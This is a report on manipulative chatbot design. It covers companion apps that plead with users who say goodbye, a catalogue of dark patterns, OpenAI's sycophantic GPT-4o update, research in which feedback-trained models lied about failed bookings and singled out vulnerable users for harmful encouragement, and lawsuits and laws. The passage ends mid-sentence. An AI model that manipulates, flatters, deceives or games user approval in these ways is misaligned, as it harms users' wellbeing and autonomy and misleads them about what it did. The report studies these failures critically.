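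Some replies, such as "You're leaving already?", could be read as ordinary politeness. Even without that whole category, about a quarter of the replies from the five apps would still count as manipulative. The manipulative replies also appeared after only four exchanges, so they did not depend on a long relationship with the user.

### What the replies did to people

An audit can't show whether the tactics work, so the researchers tested them in preregistered experiments, recording their analysis plans before collecting the data.

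In the first experiment, 1,161 American adults each spent 15 minutes talking to "Jessie", a companion the researchers had built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The app then told them their required time was over and had them send a goodbye. Jessie replied with either a friendly farewell (the control) or one of five tactics from the audit, chosen at random. Participants could then end the conversation or continue for up to ten minutes. They earned a little extra for staying, but nobody told them this beforehand. The researchers didn't test the sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye, although the Harvard Gazette reports that all six worked.

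All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer than the friendly farewell did. The strongest was the fear-of-missing-out message, in which Jessie said it wanted to say one more thing before the user left. People who received it sent 3.6 further messages on average, compared with 0.23 in the control group. The increase is more than 14 times the control average, hence the widely repeated "14-fold" figure. The multiple is so large partly because hardly anyone in the control group wrote again. In absolute terms, the message added three or four messages and about 82 seconds to the conversation.

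The other four tactics led to an average of 0.9 to 1.6 further messages. To see what people were writing, the researchers read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply. In three quarters of them, the user said again that they were leaving. About 43% responded politely, and some reassured the chatbot or offered to come back later. One participant, told that Jessie existed solely for them, replied more bluntly, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

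Much of the extra engagement from these four tactics may therefore have been users saying goodbye a second time, since a plea or a question invites an answer in a way that "take care" does not. Making someone excuse themselves twice is an imposition, and it could add up for a person who uses the app every night, but this experiment does not show that the tactics can keep people talking for long.

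The experiment could also have underestimated the effect, because its participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes and many people know their companions far better. De Freitas's earlier research found that about half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their chatbot. On the other hand, the participants hadn't chosen when to leave, so they may have had less reason to go than users who end a conversation on their own.

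### Curiosity, anger and enjoyment

Participants also rated how they had felt just after Jessie's reply, and the researchers tested which feelings accounted for the extra engagement. Curiosity helped explain the effect of the fear-of-missing-out message. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words under all five tactics but not the extra time, which is consistent with people typing a quick retort and leaving. Enjoyment explained none of the effects, and neither did guilt, perhaps because participants had known Jessie so briefly.

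A second experiment, with 1,160 people from a nationally representative sample, tested the fear-of-missing-out message after 5 or 15 minutes of conversation. The message worked about equally well after either length of conversation. It raised average curiosity from about 50 to 68 points out of 100 after the short conversation and from 52 to 68 after the long one, but enjoyment hardly changed.

The result for enjoyment is the paper's main evidence that people were not simply having a good time. It is suggestive but doesn't settle the question. The enjoyment questions measured whether people had expected continuing to be fun, and people can enjoy something more than they expected. Curiosity can also be a good reason to continue, as it is when someone stays up late reading a detective novel.

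A better objection to the fear-of-missing-out message is that Jessie, the chatbot, had nothing in particular to say when it promised "one more thing", because the researchers had written the line in advance. The user believed otherwise and stayed because of it, which makes the message deceptive even if what followed was charming. The same words would be honest if a companion had something specific to say, such as wishing the user luck in a job interview the next morning.

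The plea "I need you" is as open as the father's guilt-tripping, so it is hard to classify under the hidden-influence account. On Klenk's account, it is manipulation if the system produces such pleas only because they keep people talking.

### The cost to the company

In the last experiment, 1,137 people imagined using an app from a fictional company and read one short exchange that ended with a goodbye and the chatbot's reply. They then rated how likely they would be to quit the app or warn others about it, whether the company should be liable, and whether it deserved to be sued. The table shows some of these ratings alongside the results of the first experiment.

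| Chatbot's reply | Messages after goodbye | Seconds after goodbye | Wish to quit, out of 100 | Deserves to be sued, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.23 | 16 | 46 | 17 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 | 17 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 | 37 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 | 20 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 | 16 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 | 31 |

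People reacted worse to restraint and emotional neglect on every measure. Average willingness to complain about the app to others was 67 for restraint and 62 for emotional neglect, compared with 35 in the control group. Pressure to respond made people more inclined to quit and complain but did not significantly change their views about liability. Premature exit increased only the belief that the company should be liable, and fear of missing out had no significant effect on any rating.

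The participants were reading about an imaginary app, and the legal ratings are lay opinions, so the results can't predict how many customers would leave or what a court would decide. Still, the pattern suggests that self-interest alone won't make companies behave well, because the CHI workshop's business argument against deceptive design holds here for the crudest tactics but not for the most effective one.

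De Freitas advised companies to consider dropping the tactics or "maybe only using some of them rather than others". This is sensible commercial advice, but a company could follow it by deleting the arm-grabbing and keeping the selfie. He seems aware of the problem, and suggested in an interview with Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that regulators might want to define which imperceptible tactics are acceptable. He also said that people are poor at detecting manipulation by fear of missing out. His own data suggest a slightly different explanation, because readers rated the fear-of-missing-out message as more manipulative than the control but didn't hold it against the company.

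### Thirty-seven patterns

Goodbyes are only one place where a chatbot can work against its user. In May 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology published a much wider catalogue by Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*. They started from published lists of dark patterns on websites, in games and elsewhere, kept those that could apply to chatbots, and looked for examples. The resulting 37 patterns fall into five groups:

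- **Data and memory exploitation.** Asked to keep a secret, Meta AI promised, "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul", although company staff may read users' chats.
- **Informationally misleading design.** A chatbot claims that it never makes things up, or presents itself as a therapist.
- **User autonomy compromised for engagement.** Replika rewards people for logging in every day, and ChatGPT has ended answers with teasers about what it could reveal next.
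- **False social and emotional connection.** This group includes guilt at goodbyes, invented experiences such as having watched a film, and sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of truth.
- **Incentivised and coercive monetisation.** Replika sent a user blurred "romantic selfies" that turned out to require a paid upgrade.

The companion app Cute AI is one of the clearest examples. It begs users to stay, then gives them a choice between "no problem" and "still leave cruelly", according to 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots*.

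The catalogue lists patterns to look for but doesn't measure how often they occur. Joshi and colleagues had no evidence that any company was targeting users at vulnerable moments, and they had not yet seen a chatbot demand payment to prevent the loss of something the user already had. Some of their examples are also debatable. They describe ChatGPT's offer to interpret a medical report as "safety blackmail", a pattern in which a service exploits a stressful moment to collect more data. But the user had asked for help with lab results, and ChatGPT advised leaving out names and ID numbers.

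### Patterns that nobody designed

Someone has to add a pre-ticked box to a website, but a chatbot could plead with users to stay without any designer deciding that it should. Its replies come from a language model, whose output depends on its training data, later fine-tuning, the developer's instructions, safety measures and the user's own messages. The model could learn to plead from romantic fiction, or because people rated pleading replies highly. Joshi and colleagues therefore define a dark pattern by its effect on users, whether or not anyone intended it.

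They still hold companies responsible, arguing that differences between platforms show the influence of design choices even where the exact words come from the model. The farewell audit supports this argument, since the rate ranged from 59% on PolyBuzz to zero on Flourish. Some of that difference may come from the characters rather than the company's instructions. Character.ai users can create their own characters, and possessiveness may be part of what makes a boyfriend character popular. The farewell paper leaves open whether the tactics come from training, developers' instructions or side effects of fine-tuning, and whether designers know about them.

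A company can be responsible for these replies even if we don't know whether it planned them, because they are easy to foresee. It can send its own chatbot two hundred goodbyes and read the replies, as the researchers did. If it has done so and changed nothing, it is a poor excuse that it didn't originally plan them.

Joshi and colleagues also separate features that some users want from those that companies should avoid altogether. The first group includes role play, cute characters, invented memories and daily rewards. For these, they recommend clear explanations, easy ways to opt out, and choices that users can reverse. The second group includes playing on users' emotions to steer their decisions, targeting them when they are vulnerable, and slipping in purchases. But an attachment that the user sought becomes a dark pattern if the company later uses it to sell an upgrade.

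### Is warmth what customers are paying for?

Companion makers argue that closeness helps people. Replika tells new users that it will help them manage stress and anxiety "by being a companion that truly cares". Joshi and colleagues consider this misleading because software can't care. But many customers presumably understand that and value the conversations anyway, and a designer could fairly reply that a companion without affection would be a worse product.

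Users' accounts give this reply some support. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) compared heavy users of Replika and ChatGPT, and found that these users saw chatbots as a complement to human relationships, with benefits that people could not give them. The users also struggled with the contradiction of being deeply attached to something they did not regard as a person. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) found that active Replika users felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn its loss more than the loss of other technologies.

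Users' closeness to companion chatbots can be read as a sign of a good product or as a measure of the company's power over its customers. When Replika made its chatbots less romantic in 2023, some attached users suffered mental health crises, according to 404 Media. *Cruel companionship* (2025), an article in *New Media & Society*, argues that companion products can turn intimacy into a commodity through emotionally manipulative design. Its framework comes from the theorist Lauren Berlant's idea of "cruel optimism", an attachment to something that gets in the way of one's own flourishing.

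The effect of companion chatbots on people's social lives seems to depend on the person and the amount of use. Joshi and colleagues cite studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness, including one by De Freitas and co-authors. They also cite a longitudinal randomised trial by Fang and co-authors as evidence that extensive use can increase loneliness, isolate people from their social circles and deepen their dependence on the chatbot. Both findings can be true, since a single conversation can cheer someone up even if talking to a chatbot for five hours a day leaves them less time for friends. But heavy use is hard to interpret, because people who are becoming lonelier may turn to a chatbot more often. The Americans in Pew's poll who expected chatbots to hurt lonely people may be right about only some users.

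If heavy use does cause harm, tactics that prolong conversations push people toward it, though nobody has yet shown how far. De Freitas and his co-authors call for long-term studies of real users, and for research on adolescents, who make up a large share of the audience and may be easier to influence.

Companies have responded to worries about long or confusing conversations mostly by adding notices. Character.ai displays disclaimers that its characters are artificial. Some people also use ChatGPT, a general assistant, for company. Its developer, OpenAI, acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, and it added reminders to take a break. Joshi and colleagues point out that one such reminder showed "keep chatting" on a large black button, while the option to leave was small text reading "This was helpful".

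Lawmakers have also favored reminders that a companion is a machine, particularly after deaths that families linked to chatbots. Michal Luria, who co-wrote the catalogue, told Karpas that nearly all users already know they are talking to a machine, and that knowing it does not change how their brains respond. The sociologist Sherry Turkle similarly observed that owners of the Tamagotchi, a 1990s toy with a digital creature that died if neglected, looked after it even though they knew it wasn't alive. The people who wished Jessie well as they left also knew they were talking to an AI.

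Changing the goodbye itself would be more useful. The control reply in the first experiment was warm, telling people to take care and wishing them a calm and peaceful day. A company can therefore offer warmth without obstructing anyone's exit, which is a strong answer to the claim that customers are paying for these tactics.

This answer is weaker for customers who want a jealous or needy character. For them, being begged to stay may be part of the story, as being frightened is part of a horror film. Joshi and colleagues would let people opt in to simulated emotion, but they want companies to avoid playing on users' emotions altogether, for example by having a chatbot imply that a departing user is neglecting it. That seems to rule out such pleas even for people who enjoy them. They also suggest that chatbots might start with their social and emotional layers switched off. That makes sense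 for a homework assistant, but on a companion app it would remove what the customer came for. A narrower default would keep the affection and leave out the pleading until a user asked for it, which would also let companies see how many customers want it.

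## The flattering version of ChatGPT and the users who wanted it back

A companion app that begs a user to stay works against a wish the user has just stated. Flattery is harder to object to, because people enjoy it and return to it voluntarily. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that flattered people so heavily that users complained, and the company withdrew it within days. That August it removed the underlying model, GPT-4o, and restored it after other users protested. They wanted GPT-4o without the April update, but many of them liked it for a milder form of the same flattery.

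### Five days in April

GPT-4o had been available in ChatGPT since May 2024, and OpenAI had revised it several times. The company began releasing another update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

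In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user complained of "absurd, unearned praise" and quoted a reply containing the words "You are divine and chosen". The user called this manipulation. OpenAI said the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, blamed the flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback. Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained more fully that the update had combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a new reward to the model's training, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies.

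### How a thumbs-up can teach flattery

In this part of post-training, several reward signals score each response. Some reflect whether it is correct, safe or helpful, and others whether users like it. Training weighs the signals against each other.

Suppose someone shows ChatGPT a business plan with a serious flaw. One reply points out the flaw, and another calls the plan brilliant. The scores below are invented.

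| | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the main signals | 8 | 6 |
| Score from user ratings | 5 | 9 |
| Total if ratings count for 10% | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| Total if ratings count for 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

Increasing the weight on ratings shifts training from favouring candour to favouring flattery, even though neither reply has changed and nobody at the company has decided that the model should flatter. OpenAI did not publish the weights it used, but it described a similar effect. It believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

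A thumbs-up records that a user liked a reply at the time, before the person with the flawed plan has lost any money. A thumbs-down is more informative because, as OpenAI pointed out, it usually means something went wrong.

The same weakness explains why the user tests looked good. Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test that gave the new model to a small number of users and compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These measures closely resembled the reward that had helped cause the problem, so a model trained to please users was likely to pass. OpenAI's other evaluations covered areas such as mathematics, coding and malicious use, and none of the checks required for release tracked sycophancy.

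Some of OpenAI's expert testers did have doubts. Their job was to talk to the model at length and judge whether it followed OpenAI's written rules, which discourage sycophancy. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy specifically, and some worried more about the change in tone, but a few reported that the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI relied on the good numbers rather than this vague impression, and later called that "the wrong call".

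OpenAI's early assessment of the cause doesn't show how much the ratings contributed compared with the other changes. Its account of the decision is easier to believe because it embarrasses the company. In that account, OpenAI also admits that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". OpenAI could therefore have predicted the outcome, which makes it responsible by Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander's standard.

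### A warning from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had described the danger about six months earlier in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models that played the users.

The trained model learned to do whatever earned approval. When a booking failed, it told the simulated customer that the booking had succeeded, because these customers disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see what had happened. It agreed with political opinions, however extreme. In therapy-style conversations, it encouraged drug use, theft or violence if the user seemed to want encouragement. The original model had gone through safety training and rarely did any of this, yet the new behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

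In those first experiments every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore made most of the therapy users reward good advice and only a minority reward harmful encouragement. Even when that minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and give them harmful encouragement, while it behaved properly with everyone else. This strategy earns the best ratings, because treating all users the same way would lose the approval of one group or the other.

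The descriptions made the task easier by portraying the vulnerable users as gullible or overdependent, but the result held when the researchers removed that clue. They found the same growth in harmful behaviour with larger models from Google.

The attempted fixes worked poorly. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when safety data made up three-quarters of the total. Using another model to filter out bad conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model then started talking customers out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

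The researchers designed these simulated users to be exploitable, and the models are now very old. The experiment shows what this kind of training can produce, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that GPT-4o singled anyone out. Still, tests that average over all users can miss serious harm to a few of them. A company could see excellent ratings while its chatbot seriously harmed one user in fifty. In the 2% version, standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between the harmful model and the original.

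### What flattering advice does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested commercial models and human participants. They first gave 11 models 11,587 questions and statements about people's behaviour and measured how often the replies explicitly endorsed what the person had done or planned to do.

About 3,000 of these were ordinary requests for advice, and human advisers had endorsed the person's actions 39% of the time. Another 2,000 came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The rest described potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

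The paper's headline result, that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans", is easy to misread. The figure appears to be an average gap in percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. That is a much larger difference than the wording suggests. On the ordinary requests, a gap of 48 points would mean that models endorsed about 87% of actions. However, the rates for the advice requests and the harmful acts cover only replies that clearly took a side, and fewer than a third of a typical model's replies did.

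The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
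|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or a machine-like reply | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The percentages compare people who received flattering replies with those who received critical ones. Repairing the relationship included apologising or changing one's own behaviour. When participants drafted messages to the other person, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones.

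Participants nevertheless preferred the flattering AI. They rated its replies 9% to 15% higher for quality and trusted it more. After the live chats, they were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. Many called it "objective" or "fair".

The comparison may exaggerate the effect of flattery alone. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the instructions for the live chats in a preprint of the paper. One version of GPT-4o had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had to treat them as the opposite, so some of the gap may have come from the second version's criticism. The researchers tried neutral replies, but found that people often read them as approval. The real conflicts were also ambiguous, so some participants who came away feeling justified may have been right.

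Neither a warm tone nor a label saying that the reply came from an AI significantly affected how people judged the dispute. The harm came from the content, so a company can remove the automatic agreement and keep the friendly manner, just as a companion app can say a warm goodbye without pleading. Telling users that the adviser is a machine would probably achieve little.

The flattering replies to the imagined disputes came from a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, months before the April update. Its sycophancy was subtle enough that people mistook it for fairness. The April version flattered users so crudely that they noticed within days.

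### Removal, protest and retirement

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users objected strongly, and OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), some users had grown attached to GPT-4o.

OpenAI (2026) later wrote that the subscribers who protested had said they needed more time to move some of their work, such as generating creative ideas, to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. The company said it had used this feedback in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people choose a "Friendly" style and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. With these options in place, it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, though software developers could still pay to build on it.

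OpenAI also justified the retirement by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that is a share of all ChatGPT users, it understates the demand, because people on free accounts had lost the option in August. It could also be a lot of people, since 0.1% of the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had in April 2025 would be half a million, though fewer people use ChatGPT on any one day.

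Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users had started building replacements. A psychologist told him that "feel-good hormones" make it hard to let go. That may be right, but they also make it hard to let go of friends and dogs, so the explanation doesn't show that the attachment was unhealthy.

### What the lawsuits allege

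Other people say GPT-4o severely harmed them or their relatives. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves. By 1 December the coordinated cases numbered 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

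Early on the morning of his death, Zane Shamblin indicated to ChatGPT that it was time to end his life, and the chatbot replied with an affectionate farewell that praised him, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal. The father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, told KQED for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) that ChatGPT had led his son to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents the Habib family, also represents Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who are now recovering and say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them with psychosis.

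State governments have also sued OpenAI, with Florida filing in June 2026 and eight more states on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. They also cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and make people dependent.

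All of these are allegations. The order coordinating the California cases settles where and how they proceed. In a separate federal case, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions before he killed his mother and himself. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a judge refused to dismiss that case on 13 April 2026, but the argument he rejected was that the family had already sued in a state court. Neither ruling establishes that ChatGPT caused a death or that its design was defective. At the start of December, KQED was still describing the families as learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

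Causation will be hard to prove. Chat records show what the model wrote, but not what the person would have done without it, and many people turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress. OpenAI's apology for the April update is of limited help to the plaintiffs, because that version was available for only about five days. Hill and Works describe months of conversations, so they need to show that the ordinary product was dangerous. OpenAI's published account is better evidence of carelessness than of the motive the states allege. Some of the families may not need to prove carelessness or motive. The parents in another case, *Raine*, rely partly on strict product liability, which depends on whether a product was as safe as an ordinary customer would expect.

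### Does a user's approval show respect for autonomy?

The subscribers who wanted GPT-4o back can fairly complain of paternalism. They are adults, they had found something that helped them write or made their evenings more pleasant, and most presumably came to no harm. OpenAI seems sympathetic, since it promises a version of ChatGPT based on "treating adults like adults". It gave low usage and better replacements as its reasons for retiring the model, and never said it was doing so for users' own good.

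The families' strongest reply concerns people to whom this argument doesn't apply. Charbel Habib, Mathias's father, accepts that AI will benefit humanity but asks what purpose a chatbot serves by engaging with children. The enthusiasm of a 15-year-old, or of someone in a manic episode, is weak evidence that a conversation respects their autonomy. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) reports that a man with bipolar disorder sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that its chatbot had encouraged his manic thinking before he attempted suicide.

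Approval can mislead even when it comes from healthy adults. The participants who called the flattering chatbot "objective" approved of it in the mistaken belief that it was an honest adviser. On Klenk's indifference account, a reply is manipulative if training selected it only because such replies earn a thumbs-up, even if the user is grateful for it.

The protesters' approval deserves more weight than a thumbs-up rating, because GPT-4o's flattery had been public knowledge since April and they still wanted the model back after trying its successor. Someone who knows that a model flatters and wants it for company or brainstorming is making a choice that others should respect. But the same person may be misled when asking it whether to leave a husband or stop taking a medicine, because people can know that a model flatters without knowing which of its answers are flattery.

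One way to tell the difference would be to show people what the model would have said if they had leaned the other way. Suppose the model praises a user's decision to quit her job, and she learns that it would have praised a decision to stay just as warmly. If she still values the answer, her approval is meaningful. Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences may shift once sycophancy becomes visible, but they didn't test this.

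A company that measures satisfaction has little reason to run such a test, because the result could only lower its scores. After the April update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when the A/B results look good. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces will be enough, since users prefer the models that mislead them. They propose that regulators require behavioural audits before release. An audit could also consider people who never press either button, such as the friend who doesn't get an apology.

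## Laws on companion chatbots

No court has yet decided whether a chatbot's maker is liable for a user's death. But 16 American states had passed laws on chatbots by the end of July 2026, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Joint Commission on Technology and Science, which does research for Virginia's legislature. Most proposals require companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to respond when someone mentions suicide. Lawmakers disagree more about whether to restrict the features that make people attached to a chatbot.

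### How deaths led to laws

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide after months of talking to characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October and later campaigned for California's first companion chatbot law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis written for lawmakers, lists several lawsuits by other families. The family of Juliana Peralta, who was 13, alleges that Character.AI's chatbots manipulated her emotionally and encouraged her to isolate herself. A Texas family alleges that the chatbots encouraged an autistic teenager to harm himself and turned him against his parents.

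In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle suits by families in four states. Google had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders. The settlements did not resolve whether the chatbots had caused the deaths at issue in the suits. Kentucky sued Character.AI the same month over design that the state says hooks children, and Pennsylvania sued in May over a character called Emilie that presented itself as a "Doctor of Psychiatry".

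By then, Character.AI had barred under-18s from open-ended chats. JCOTS doubts that voluntary steps like this are enough, because social media companies made similar commitments that mostly failed to prevent harm. States also had a legal reason to focus on children, because a White House order that discouraged them from passing onerous AI laws made an exception for child safety.

### What the laws require

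California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243 in October 2025. The California Legislature's summary for members, *SB 243* (2025), presents the act as a response to "emotional manipulation risks", but the act does not prohibit chatbots from emotionally manipulating people. Its text, in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), mainly requires notices and a crisis plan. Several advocacy groups withdrew their support after lawmakers made changes that industry had requested, such as exemptions for smart speakers and some video game characters.

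New York had passed its own law earlier in 2025, and it took effect that November. It requires reminders for users of all ages, whereas SB 243 requires them only for users the company knows to be minors.

The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules in December 2025 for services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with people. The draft forbade providers to design services with the aim of replacing users' social lives or making them addicted, and it required a guardian's consent before a minor could use a service for emotional companionship.

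Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 1119, or Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents are suing OpenAI. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the act.

| | SB 243 | New York | Adam's Law | China's December 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Telling users it is AI** | If a reasonable person would be misled, and always for known minors | At the start and every three hours | Repeated notices for children; the chatbot must not claim to be human | For all users, with extra reminders if they seem dependent |
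| **Time limits** | A break reminder every three hours for known minors | None | One hour per session and two hours a day for children, unless a parent changes this | A break reminder after two hours |
| **Suicide risk** | Referral to a crisis service | Reasonable efforts to detect it, and referral | Referral, plus an alert to a linked parent or a direct route to a helpline if the danger is imminent | A person takes over the conversation and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
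| **Leaving a conversation** | No rule | No rule | The chatbot must not discourage a child from taking breaks | The service must not obstruct users and must stop when asked |
| **Enforcement** | Injured people can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | Attorney general | Public prosecutors, and children who suffer actual harm | Government regulators |

Only the last two address the pleas and teasers that De Freitas and his co-authors found companion chatbots using when users say goodbye. A chatbot can still tell an adult in California or New York that leaving would break its heart.

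SB 243 also gives companies a reason not to find out how old their users are, because its rules for minors apply only when the operator knows that someone is under 18. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that the new act removes this incentive by requiring companies either to determine each user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for children. The act defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, not how its maker advertises it, so Eichen and Leong expect the act to cover some general assistants too.

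Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its new duties start on 1 July. The act also deletes SB 243's rules for known minors and sets no later date for that deletion. For six months, California may therefore require neither the old break reminders nor the new time limits. SB 243's general notice and crisis protocol remain.

### The bill Newsom vetoed

On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have barred companies from offering minors any companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm or violence, or of engaging in sexually explicit interactions. The ban would also have covered chatbots that could offer unsupervised therapy or prioritize validating a child over keeping the child safe.

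Common Sense Media, the child-safety group that sponsored the bill, had concluded that companion apps posed unacceptable risks to anyone under 18. The bill's supporters wanted companies to make these products safe before giving them to children. Trade associations, including TechNet, objected that the wording was so broad that companies might have to shut teenagers out of useful tools such as tutors. Newsom largely agreed, writing in his veto message that he supported the aim but that the restrictions might amount to a total ban for minors, who needed to learn to use AI safely. He promised to work on another bill the following year.

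The dispute depended heavily on the word "capable". JCOTS points out that even developers can't know in advance how a chatbot will answer a prompt, so Newsom was probably right that few chatbots could have met the standard. But supporters could agree and still argue that a company shouldn't offer children a product it can't stop from encouraging suicide.

JCOTS cites a study of chat logs from 19 people who said that long use of chatbots had seriously harmed them. When these users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots encouraged or facilitated self-harm in almost 10% of cases. The rate for ordinary users is presumably much lower, since the researchers chose people who had reported serious harm.

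In early 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI proposed a ballot measure on chatbots, but they dropped the plan after other campaigners objected to bypassing the legislature. Adam's Law built on their proposal and replaces AB 1064's test with a duty to take "reasonable measures". A company can therefore offer a chatbot that sometimes fails if it has made a reasonable effort to prevent the failure. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the act, saying that it combined strong protections with access to useful tools. Forlini (2026) suggests in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that the act could become a national standard.

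Other companies were less enthusiastic. In July a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill's requirements too prescriptive and burdensome, and a group representing start-ups complained about the cost. The final act is weaker than the July version in several respects:

- Independent audits were to be annual. Now the first is due by 2029, with others generally every two years, and companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032.
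- Companies would have had to alert a linked parent within 12 hours to a substantial risk of various harms. Now the duty arises only when suicide or self-harm is a credible and imminent threat, and a company can meet it by connecting the child to a helpline instead.
- Approved researchers would have had access to anonymised audit data. The final act leaves this out.

But lawmakers also restricted features central to companion products. A chatbot must not simulate romantic interest in a child, claim a special understanding based on their relationship, or encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support. It must also avoid flattery out of proportion to the context.

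The loss of researchers' access matters because chatbot conversations are private. Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, points out that outsiders can study a social network by collecting public posts, but only the user and the company can see a chat. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's team on machine-learning ethics, wants outside auditors to test chatbots against legal standards that the companies don't write.

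### Virginia's case for regulating design

Virginia's legislature considered two chatbot bills in 2026 and passed neither. Legislators requested a study by the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) because the bills had failed, according to Kira Allmann, who wrote the study and spoke to Hendrix (*Virginia Eyes AI Chatbot Rules as Observable Risks Warrant Action*, 2026). The study recommends that legislators try again with a law that targets design features rather than content.

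The main argument for extending these laws beyond companion apps is that people also find companionship in chatbots that aren't marketed for it. In a British survey of teenagers who used AI companions, the favourite was ChatGPT. Another British study found that only 5% of people who used AI for emotional support used chatbots marketed for companionship. A law limited to companion apps would miss most of this use. The features that worry researchers, including sycophancy, imitation of human feelings, prolonged conversations and obstacles to leaving, appear in both kinds of product.

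The study therefore proposes these options:

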